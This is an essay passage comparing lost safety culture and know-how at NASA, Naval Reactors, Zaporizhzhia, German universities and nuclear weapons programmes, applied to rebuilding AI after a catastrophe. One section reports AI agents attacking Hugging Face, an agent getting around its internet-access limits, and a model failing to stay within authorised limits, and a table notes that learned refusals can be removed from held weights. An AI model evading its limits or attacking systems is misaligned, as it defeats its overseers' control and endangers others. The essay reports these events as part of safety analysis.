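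### What NASA wrote down after Challenger

The US space agency NASA had a detailed written account of how its safety practice had failed, and it failed in much the same way 17 years later. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the president, found that NASA had seen earlier damage to the seals and come to accept it. Managers had also required engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

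The commission recommended a new joint, a launch rate that matched NASA's resources, and a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA redesigned the joint and created the office but, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), never gave the office that authority. The space centres kept their own safety staff, funded mostly by the projects they were supposed to check. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA didn't change the funding.

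The shuttle programme's budget then lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA cut safety staff, passed much of the checking to contractors and reduced mandatory inspections by more than half, even though the commission's recommendations were available the whole time.

The new problem was foam, which broke off the fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle. The original design did not allow for this, but each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers took the damage as evidence that the design could tolerate it, as they had with the seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

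One reform after *Challenger* probably made the problem worse. NASA began labelling familiar problems "in-family" so staff could concentrate on new ones. Foam became an in-family problem and got less attention. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster, but managers gave the event a lower status than earlier foam losses and postponed the deadline for a fix until after the next two flights.

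The second of those flights was *Columbia*'s, in January 2003. Foam hit its wing during launch, and engineers at several centres began to study the strike without waiting for orders. Some asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers cancelled the request and apologised to the department for not using the proper channels. They then asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which in effect meant proving that the strike was dangerous, but the engineers needed the pictures to prove it. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

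The managers had reversed the burden of proof, as the Rogers Commission had described. Individual engineers were still cautious, but they could not get managers to act on their concerns. Engineers at one centre who had kept their doubts to themselves later explained that people "need to stick to their expertise".

The parallel between the two accidents is partly one scholar's interpretation. Vaughan, who had already written a book about *Challenger*, wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). But the staff cuts and the cancelled request happened whether or not her theory is right.

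The board described organisational culture as a force that persists when key people leave, and at NASA an older "can-do" attitude from the Moon landings lasted for decades. The reforms, however, faded because they were recent and leaders had to keep paying for them. If AI companies have also added their safety habits to an older culture of working fast, they could lose those habits without any catastrophe.

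### Where the lessons lasted

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, taught the lessons of *Challenger* more thoroughly than NASA did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that Naval Reactors had trained more than 5,000 of its own people on the accident since 1996, and that senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session. NASA had not used any of its past accidents to train new engineers, though it had a database of lessons learned that managers could choose to consult.

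Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement, keeps its director for at least eight years and regularly sends headquarters staff to work in the field. By 2003 it had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, a related Navy programme that prevents flooding in submarines, trains people on the loss of two submarines in the 1960s.

So an organisation can keep a safety culture through decades of staff turnover. But the Navy replaced its people a few at a time, so experienced staff were always there to teach newcomers. SUBSAFE was also fairly well protected from budget cuts. The survivors of a catastrophe might have neither advantage. The Navy's habit of recording reasons would help them more, since AI evaluation reports often leave the reasons out.

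### The occupied plant at Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine lost its staff much faster. Russian forces have occupied it since March 2022. Before the full-scale war it employed 159 licensed specialists, the only people allowed to operate its six reactors directly. Only 22 were left by April 2026, according to Ukraine's state nuclear company, Energoatom, cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026). Energoatom also accuses Russia of detaining and torturing employees and pressing them to sign contracts with Russia's nuclear company. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, has counted at least 78 illegal detentions.

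The plant also lost many of its instructors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the training centre had 119 of its original 260 when IAEA inspectors asked. The plant told the inspectors that it had enough certified staff and that every essential post was filled.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April 2026 that staffing was not a major issue because all six reactors were in cold shutdown. Energoatom considers staffing far below a safe level. Both may be right, since a shut-down reactor needs far fewer skilled people than one producing power. Energoatom also has a reason to stress the danger, while Grossi needs Russia's cooperation to keep inspectors at the plant. The IAEA acknowledged in *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) that restrictions on its inspectors limited what it could assess.

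In the three months that report covers, the IAEA judged that six of its seven conditions for nuclear safety in wartime were fully or partly compromised. Russian troops and military equipment were at the site, and inspectors heard gunfire. Maintenance has suffered too. In March 2026 Grossi said that the lack of outside power lines was limiting electrical repairs (IAEA, 2026). The plant also continues to have difficulty carrying out a full preventive maintenance plan, according to the agency (Nuclear Engineering International).

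Even so, some safety practice has held at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The plant had lost all outside power nine times by July 2025, and lost it for the 28th time on 25 November 2026, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). Its emergency diesel generators started again. Without them, the nuclear fuel, which still gives off heat after a shutdown, could eventually overheat. The IAEA has also helped by keeping staff at the plant and negotiating a series of local ceasefires for repairs.

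But the margin for error has shrunk. To save fuel, the plant changed its procedure so that from 25 September 2026 only four of its 20 generators start automatically (The Insider, *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов*, 2026, in Russian). Any others now depend on a reduced and exhausted staff to start them. This is sensible when diesel is short, but if nothing goes wrong for long enough, people may come to regard it as normal, as NASA did with foam.

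Nobody can say with confidence what has happened to the plant's safety culture. The IAEA's method for assessing it depends on staff speaking openly, and people who fear arrest are unlikely to tell an inspector that a procedure is unsafe. The plant has stayed safe so far, but with its reactors shut down. Survivors training or running powerful AI systems would be more like a crew restarting those reactors.

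### Judging AI developers by their documents

Most outside assessments of AI developers examine published documents, which can differ greatly from practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies, and "strong risk culture" is one of its criteria. One company scored 75% on that criterion, mainly because its policy mentions building risk-aware practices into staff's daily work.

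NASA might have scored well on the same test. Before the *Columbia* investigators examined how it worked in practice, NASA told them that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors judge whether a company looks for hidden weaknesses, as well as checking that policies exist. That would take something like the IAEA's visits, with interviews and access to internal records.

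A safety culture may also be impossible to create from instructions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on industrial disasters to AI, warns companies not to treat safety culture as a component they can add. It argues that culture influences which safety measures people understand and see as legitimate, but that people still have to carry them out. An archive could preserve a company's policies and training courses, but survivors would have to develop the culture themselves.

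### Protections that people have to keep running

Much of the protection around a closed model is daily work by the company's staff, so it would not come with the weights.

| Protection | Who keeps it going | If survivors run the weights themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Nobody, once training ends | Still there, but the holder can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Engineers, usually on the company's servers | Missing unless somebody saved and installed them |
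| Account checks | Staff who verify customers | None; anyone with the file can use the model |
| Monitoring of use | Analysts who look for misuse and close accounts | Only if the survivors keep logs and read them |
| Incident response | Staff who can fix or withdraw the model | Nobody can withdraw copies held by others |
| Authority to delay a release or stop a training run | Managers who act on testers' advice | Only what the survivors' own leaders set up |

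People who run open-weight models on their own machines already do without most of these protections. They would lose few protections in a catastrophe, but everyone else might come to depend on the same unsupervised models. A few dozen survivors would need some protections less. Companies check accounts because they serve millions of strangers, but the survivors would know one another.

The authority to stop work is harder to replace, and several companies used it in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

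In September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

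To make these pauses, the companies needed testers and engineers who could recognise a problem, managers with the power to stop expensive work, and staff who would go along with it. The model weights contain none of this. Survivors could easily appoint a leader with the power to stop work, but without skilled testers the leader would not know when to stop it.

The accounts come largely from the companies, and most of the pauses followed an incident, as is typical of a "reactive" organisation on the safety engineers' scale. The authority to pause was also discretionary. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic still paused some work that summer. Evidently a company can pause without a written promise to do so, and NASA had failed to pause despite its written procedures.

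### Less to lose, or a more careful start

AI safety culture is young, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that it is weak. If so, a catastrophe would destroy less than the argument about lost know-how implies. The catastrophe would also break up the companies whose rivalry encourages haste. NASA's can-do attitude persisted in an agency that stayed intact, but survivors of a collapse would not have to keep to the old companies' release schedules.

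MacAskill allows that survivors might build more cautious institutions, and people have sometimes done so after a disaster. The US Navy started SUBSAFE two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, and the idea of safety culture arose from the Chernobyl accident.

But in those cases people became more careful about the technology that had just failed. Survivors of a pandemic would have good reason to fear laboratories and crowded cities, but no new reason to fear AI unless it had helped cause the pandemic. They might even see AI as the quickest way to restore medicine and food production. Poverty and war also tend to make people accept technical risks they would otherwise refuse.

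Caution may not last either. Government auditors found serious faults in NASA's new safety office only four years after *Challenger*, whereas survivors of a catastrophe might need decades to rebuild frontier AI. The survivors would probably be most careful if AI had contributed to the disaster and people who remembered it were still in charge when powerful systems returned.

The safety-margin formula leaves out safety culture. It measures when alignment methods will be ready and assumes that developers will use them, but a positive margin does little good if managers ignore their testers.

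## Scientific communities that lost their people

Governments, wars and accidents have removed roughly a tenth of a field's researchers at once, which makes it possible to study how long a field takes to recover. When such an event hits some researchers and spares similar ones more or less by chance, economists call it a natural experiment, because the careers of those spared show what would probably have happened without it. Several natural experiments bear on the argument's fourth premise, that lost know-how takes a long time to rebuild.

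### Dismissals and bombs

German and Austrian universities lost many scientists in the 1930s and many buildings in the 1940s. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used both losses to ask whether research depends more on people or facilities.

On 7 April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews, anyone else with a Jewish grandparent, and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. At first the law exempted people who had held their posts since 1914 or had lost a close relative in the First World War, but the government withdrew the exemption in 1935 and extended the dismissals to Austria in 1938. German universities dismissed more than 1,000 academics. Waldinger's 2012 draft of the same study has figures that show how prominent they were.

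| Field | Share of scientists dismissed, 1933–40 | Their share of top-journal papers before 1933 | Their share of citations to papers from before 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

Losses varied widely, even within one university. Heidelberg dismissed 60% of its mathematicians and almost 10% of its chemists, but no physicists. Onozuka (2012) points out in a Japanese review of Waldinger's work that most researchers had not known whether a colleague had Jewish grandparents, so they had probably treated the people who were later dismissed like anyone else. That makes it less likely that these departments were already in decline.

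The bombing was close to random. British bombers flew mostly at night, and only about a fifth got within five miles of their target, according to a Progress Forum essay on the study. An October 1941 raid aimed at Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other cities. Some university buildings burned down, while others survived the war intact.

Waldinger collected data on the scientists in every physics, chemistry and mathematics department at seven points between 1926 and 1980, along with their publications in leading journals. He then compared how output changed in departments with different losses. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments vary), and the shortfall remained in 1980, almost 50 years after the first dismissals. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the bombed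 departments had caught up by 1961. By 1970 they were perhaps slightly ahead, possibly because they had newer laboratories.

The 2012 draft estimates that by 1980 the dismissals had reduced the affected departments' output in top journals by 9,576 papers, or 33.5%. Bombing reduced the damaged departments' output by 1,028 papers, or 5.7%, counting from 1944. The dismissed scientists published 1,181 such papers in the same period, about an eighth of the shortfall from the dismissals, so most of the missing papers were ones that other people would have written.

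### Why the German losses lasted

The loss lasted 50 years when departments lost people and about 15 when they lost buildings. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems that scientists carry knowledge nobody can replace, because if the departments had depended on what the dismissed scientists knew, the colleagues left behind should have done worse.

Using data from 1925 to 1938, Waldinger (2012) found in *Peer Effects in Science* that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts were no less productive after their university dismissed others in their field, even outstanding ones. But in another version of the study, he reports that professors were much more productive with good co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked, and that department quality mattered a great deal to doctoral students.

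So know-how seems to pass between people who work on the same problem, and much less between people who share a building. Collins's laser builders learned this way too, from people who had a working laser. The dismissals cut many of those links. According to Onozuka, joint work between the dismissed scientists and those who stayed almost stopped.

The lasting damage came mainly through hiring. The affected departments shrank, which explains only part of their decline, but they also recruited weaker scientists afterwards, especially if they had lost someone eminent. Losing a scientist from the top 5% reduced a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, at least three times the effect of losing an average one. Göttingen had been perhaps the best place in the world to study mathematics. When a Nazi official asked David Hilbert, its most famous mathematician, how the subject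 was doing there without the Jews, he is said to have replied that there was no mathematics in Göttingen any more.

Departments compete for recruits, though, and a promising young physicist who avoided a damaged department usually went to another one, in Germany or abroad. Waldinger compares departments with one another, so a recruit who chose an undamaged department over a damaged one widens the gap between them without any loss to physics. The 33.5% is therefore a good estimate of the affected departments' loss but a poor estimate of the loss to science as a whole.

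The skills of the dismissed scientists also mostly survived. The great majority emigrated, and most of them found posts at foreign universities, mainly in the United States, Britain, Turkey, Palestine and Switzerland. Of the very few who stayed in Germany, most died in concentration camps or killed themselves. Einstein and John von Neumann went to Princeton, which largely took over Göttingen's place in mathematics.

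After a global catastrophe, the skills of the dead would be lost, and survivors might have no institution like Princeton to move to. In that respect the German case understates the danger to a field. But a field that had collapsed everywhere would not lose recruits to a stronger rival, as the German departments did, which kept them weak for so long. These differences have opposite effects and nobody has measured either, so Waldinger's figures cannot be converted into a number of years for AI.

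A commenter on Progress Forum raised another doubt. The bombs came from outside, but the dismissals were the deliberate policy of a regime that many good scientists detested, so perhaps people stayed away because of the policy. Comparing departments that dismissed scientists with those that dismissed nobody addresses much of this doubt, because both were under the same government. The comparison cannot rule out that young scientists resented the particular departments that had dismissed people.

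### Laboratories that nobody could buy again

Waldinger (2012), in *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact*, warns that his results may not apply to research today, which relies much more on expensive equipment. Damage claims from one raid on Cologne show how cheap science was then. According to the Progress Forum essay, the university's Chemical Institute claimed about $300,000 in 2011 money, and its Institute of Applied Physics claimed just over $800,000. The first sum is roughly what a company now pays for one server with eight leading AI chips.

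The German departments also rebuilt in a recovering economy with working factories to supply them, and the survivors of a global disaster might have neither.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, found much worse damage in modern laboratories. They identified about a hundred accidents, crimes and natural disasters that destroyed research equipment in Europe and North America without hurting anyone. They matched the 244 affected laboratory heads with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. On average the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers afterwards, and after 20 years they showed no sign of recovering.

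Nearly all the lasting harm came from losing things the scientists had made themselves. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for example, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment that anyone could buy recovered in about two years. Those in older laboratories also recovered, often by changing their subject. Baruffaldi and Gaessler think their result is compatible with Waldinger's, partly because a university department can replace a scientist whose work has been ruined, while the scientist has no similar remedy.

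Most of the tools AI researchers make for themselves are software and data, which are far easier to copy than a breed of mouse. But evaluators keep some test tasks secret so that developers cannot train models on them, and this secrecy limits the number of copies.

Today, anyone with enough money can buy chips, but if the factories stopped, the surviving chips would be as irreplaceable as the Santa Cruz strains, which would hurt capabilities research most.

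### The death of a collaborator

Sudden deaths give a cleaner test of what is lost with a person, because a dead scientist cannot continue the work in another country. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

To find the 112 stars, Azoulay and colleagues started with more than 10,000 scientists who had won large grants, many citations or major honours. They kept those who had died between 1979 and 2003 at the age of 67 or younger while still active in research, and removed anyone whose colleagues could have expected the death. The average star had written 139 papers with 47 co-authors. They compared these co-authors with similar scientists who had worked with a star who lived.

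They also investigated why the output fell. If co-authors had lost only a skilled worker, output should have fallen most for those in the middle of a project with the star. Close and recent collaborators did slightly worse, but the difference could have been chance. Losing a star with good connections to the main funding agency did no extra harm. Output fell most for co-authors who worked on the subjects nearest to the star's own, and the researchers concluded that these co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

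The star's papers were all still available, so whatever the co-authors lost was not in them. It seems more like research taste than laboratory technique. The effect is modest, though. Each co-author lost one colleague out of many, the rest of the field carried on, and the study covers medical school faculty, not students.

Losses were larger in industry. In 2018 Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used American tax and patent records to follow inventors whose co-inventors had died young. Eight years later, the survivors had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, and earned 4% less. The losses were concentrated in close-knit teams and grew with the time the team had worked together. This is fairly direct evidence that a team's shared experience has value that its members cannot take to a new partner. The small core groups at AI companies, both those who plan training runs and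 those who test for safety, are probably more like these inventors than like medical professors.

The death of an eminent scientist can also open a field to newcomers. In American biomedicine, when eminent scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the scientist's speciality, but outsiders entered it and wrote unusually well-cited papers. Established figures may discourage newcomers without meaning to. Any field that loses its leaders could benefit in this way if there are still trained people in neighbouring fields who want to enter it.

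### Journals that arrived late

In all these cases the written record survived. The First World War instead left most scientists alive but cut them off from what foreign colleagues were writing. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the effect of this isolation in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*.

The best German chemistry was still being published during the First World War, but American readers saw it very late. Arrival stamps at Harvard's library show that a leading German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to get there before the war and about 500 in 1917. It still took about 100 days in the early 1920s, because Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. There were 443 international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

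The share of scientists' citations that went to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%. They still cited the enemy's older papers much as before, which suggests they had not seen the new ones, rather than that they refused to cite them.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether this harmed the scientists' own research by comparing fields that had relied on the enemy's best work, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on work from home, such as American biology. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3%, and it fell most for the most productive scientists. An analysis of more than 6,500 obituaries showed that deaths could not explain the decline.

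Good scientists with their skills intact therefore did much worse without the latest written work. This counters the impression the German study could leave, that only people matter. But the war also ended visits, conferences and letters, so the biochemists probably also missed some of the kind of knowledge that Collins's laser builders could learn only by talking to each other. The study cannot separate the effect of losing these contacts from the effect of losing the written work.

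If a disaster left the survivors in regions that could not communicate, each region would be weakest in the subjects where its best ideas had come from elsewhere. China trains its own large models but has few people in safety jobs, so an isolated China would be like the American biochemists in safety, where it relies more on foreign ideas, and like the biologists in capabilities, where it relies on them less. This comparison holds only while new research continues elsewhere. If research stopped everywhere, no region would be missing new work, and the papers people had already downloaded would remain as useful as the enemy's pre-war papers were after 1914.

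### Survivors who leave research

Scientists can also survive a disaster and then give up science. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its research budgets collapsed and many of its best mathematicians emigrated. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2015) found that mathematicians who stayed became less productive if they had lost a strong co-author, while losing colleagues at the same institute made little difference, much as in Germany in the 1930s. Some who had lost only rivals did better, perhaps because they faced less competition in their subject.

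Others needed money to carry on. In the early 1990s a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave more than 20,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union a single payment of about $500 each, a substantial sum there at the time. Ina Ganguli (2017) compared scientists who narrowly qualified for the grant with those who narrowly missed it. The grants more than doubled the publications of people near the cut-off and made them more likely to stay in science, and the effect lasted.

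This result is encouraging because it means that a little money can save part of a field's know-how after a disaster, as long as the scientists are alive and someone knows who they are. But it also depended on donations from a rich outsider. If everyone were short of food, the equivalent support might be a ration card and an exemption from farm work.

The war in Ukraine has driven scientists abroad, reduced the time for research and damaged buildings. Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Tetiana Murovana and Wolf-Hendrik Uhlbach surveyed about 2,500 Ukrainian scientists in the autumn of 2022 and found that nearly a fifth had left the country, including many of the most active. About 15% of those who remained had stopped doing research, and many of the others had much less time for it. These figures come from the first year of a war that is now in its fifth, so they may well understate the damage. They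 also don't show how many scientists will return, which in Ukraine, as in Germany, may determine how long the damage lasts.

### Which losses would hurt AI safety more

The German departments that suffered most lost about 60% of their staff. Losing a further 10% may not do the same harm as losing the previous 10%, especially near the point where nobody is left who can do the work. A severe pandemic might kill a larger share of AI researchers than any of these studies covers, in which case their estimates would be only a rough guide.

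If a disaster killed people at random, the smaller field would be more likely to lose a skill altogether. Germany had fewer than 400 university physicists in 1931, from junior lecturers to full professors, which is close to the estimated size of technical AI safety in 2025. Many skills are held by far fewer people. If each person survives or dies independently, the probability that nobody with a given skill survives is the death rate raised to the power of the number of people who have it.

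| People with the skill | Chance that all die if 50% of people die | If 90% die | If 95% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 60% |
| 30 | Almost nil | 4% | 21% |
| 100 | Almost nil | Almost nil | 0.6% |

A skill that 100 people have is fairly safe even in a terrible pandemic, but one that only ten have could easily vanish. Real deaths are not independent, because colleagues infect one another and a single bomb can kill people who work together, so a skill shared by 30 people in one Berkeley building is less safe than it appears in the table. The same arithmetic applies to the few people in each company who make the final decisions about a large training run. But they are spread over more companies and countries than the leading safety testers, which is probably the best reason to expect capabilities know-how to survive a random loss better.

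Whether people die or scatter matters just as much. If an electromagnetic pulse destroyed the computers but left the researchers alive, safety know-how would be in the same position as Soviet mathematics, and its survival would depend on who was willing to pay for it. The emigrants of the 1930s kept their skills alive because foreign universities wanted them, but a government trying to restore its economy might hire engineers who could repair a damaged data centre and see no use for people who test whether models are deceptive.

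The Nazi dismissals did more damage than an ordinary loss of 15% because of who was dismissed. In physics, the dismissed 15% had earned 64% of the citations, whereas a random 15% would on average have earned 15%. So a pandemic that killed at random would do less damage than Waldinger's results imply for the same number of people, at least in a large field. In a small field, a few deaths could by chance include most of the leading people. A strike on San Francisco would not kill at random, so we can't assume it would do less damage than those results imply.

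The harm from losing senior people may also come late. In Germany, the established professors carried on as before, but the doctoral students and the scientists hired years afterwards were worse than they would otherwise have been. A safety field that lost its leaders might look healthy for some time, because the surviving researchers would finish their projects and safety fellowships would supply plenty of recruits. The weakness would show only when those recruits had to choose problems without anybody experienced to correct them. Capabilities research would have the same trouble with its recruits, but falling benchmark scores would reveal it earlier.

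## Technologies that had to be relearned

If mistakes in capabilities work show up sooner than mistakes in safety work, survivors of a catastrophe would probably get powerful AI working again before they could tell whether it was safe. A few organisations have had to relearn a technology after most of the people who understood it were gone, and their experience partly tests this prediction. Nuclear weapons are the best-studied example, because scholars have asked whether the world could forget how to build them.

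### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing and making nuclear weapons takes know-how as well as physics, and that this know-how might vanish if all such work stopped for about two generations. They agreed that the physics would survive disarmament, which is why people often say that nobody can uninvent the bomb. But a country that wanted the bomb again would have to work out much of the rest for itself, even with the old diagrams and perhaps some old weapons. MacKenzie reprinted the argument in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

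The original designers of the atomic bomb badly underestimated the job. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the design would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, partly because turning the physics into a working device raised engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

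The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. Designers used very large computer programs to predict how a weapon would behave. They said the programs left out some of the physics, so they adjusted the programs to match the results of past explosive tests. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured result came within 25% of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why, so it could match past tests and still be wrong about a new design.

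Nuclear weapon designers relied on judgement, a feel for which predictions to trust and which small changes to worry about. One tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and only 80 at the peak around 1976. Senior designers reviewed the work of junior ones, and no design went into production without intensive review.

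Much of this judgement went into deciding whether to trust a finished weapon. Parts picked up small scratches during manufacture, and scrapping or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much, so the factories asked the designers whether each flaw mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, answered 150 to 200 of these questions a month for each type of weapon. Someone could have made a part from the drawings and still been unable to tell whether a flaw in it mattered.

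The interviewees had reasons to stress judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and their jobs were at risk. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but noted that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. The laboratories' computer specialists also did not claim that the programs were enough, though they might have had an interest in doing so.

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that much of the know-how could disappear by accident as the designers retired. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke in effect replied in *Repairing Credibility* (2012), which describes how the laboratories came to base their trust in the weapons on simulation and smaller experiments instead of explosive tests. On that view, experts who lose one way of checking their work can build another.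 But the laboratories still had experienced designers and a large budget, and survivors of a catastrophe might have neither.

### The countries that followed

If documents were enough to build a nuclear weapon, later nuclear states should have found it easy. The table gives the approximate time each of the first five nuclear states took.

| Country | Help with the design from an earlier programme | Years to first successful test |
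|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 3 (1942–45) |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description from a spy | 4 (1945–49) |
| Britain | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | 5 (1947–52) |
| France | None known | 5 (1955–60) |
| China | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind | 9 (about 1955–64) |

All the later programmes took longer than the first, although their scientists knew that a bomb was possible. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had to explain why he needed as many as 70 people, and he eventually needed many times that number. He said that the spy's information had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work. Britain first planned for fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons, but it had more than 5,000 by 1952.

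These dates are weaker evidence for the importance of know-how than they seem. Much of the time went into building an industry to produce the nuclear material. If know-how in people's heads were the main constraint, Britain should have finished before the Soviet Union, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and the Soviet team had only papers. Britain took a year longer because it had less money for nuclear material and other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff, while Stalin gave his scientists whatever they needed.

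The first tests outside the United States also all seem to have succeeded. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until March 1955, even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, while the Soviet and British teams set out to copy a weapon that had already worked. This suggests that documents are most useful to people trying to repeat what their predecessors did.

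Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a lack of know-how probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, similarly conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly, and said that South Africa had to some extent done so.

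### Three physicists and a library

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the Nth Country Experiment. The American government began it at Livermore in 1964 to find out whether a few capable physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified information. Livermore picked three young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about the subject.

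The physicists started in the university library, which held many publications from the American programme to spread civilian nuclear power. When they wanted the result of an experiment, they wrote a description of the experiment and an intermediary passed it to bomb designers, who worked out what would have happened and sent back the result. The physicists never learned who these designers were. They submitted a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work.

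At first, nobody told them whether their design was any good. Officials sent them on a lecture tour of government agencies and laboratories. After the last talk, a Livermore designer finally told them that their weapon, which was never built, would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor for a new nuclear state was material, not scientific know-how. That is fair for design on paper, but the experiment didn't test manufacture, which gave the real programmes most of their practical trouble. The three physicists also had a great advantage over survivors with a library, because experienced designers supplied the results of their experiments.

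The three physicists had a design that would probably have worked, but they needed an expert to tell them so. Without one, they would have had to build and test it. They also had to produce only a credible design. They did not have to show that the weapon would be safe to store or would still work after years on a shelf, which is what Livermore's designers were judging when they looked at scratched parts. So the experiment supports the claim that outsiders can recover a crude capability from open sources, but the claim that they cannot recover assurance depends on other evidence.

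### Fogbank

The best-known case of forgetting in the American nuclear weapons programme involves Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads. The factory that made it closed in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed more Fogbank.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. NNSA had also dismantled the old facilities, apart from a small pilot plant. The gap had lasted roughly ten years, in a rich country at peace.

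NNSA saw the danger and planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the factory started about a year late, partly because NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety guidelines and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle the dispute. NNSA stopped funding the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other work, then resumed in 2004. It set the substitute aside because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again, although its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against that assumption.

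In March 2007 NNSA found that its final batches of Fogbank were faulty. An emergency effort failed to fix the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

A 2009 Los Alamos article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, traces the problem to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The impurity turned out to be essential, and a modern cleaning process removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that it mattered. *Curating the Stockpile*, a commentary by NukeWatch, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, cites the article as evidence that existing programmes could keep the weapons reliable without new designs, since the laboratories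 had solved the problem once they gave it priority.

The cause complicates the usual story, because better records would probably not have mentioned the impurity, and a retired worker might not have thought to mention it either. The laser builders in Collins's study similarly relied on a transformer without realising it. But a veteran could have told the new staff which of their results looked odd, and that might have led them to the cause sooner.

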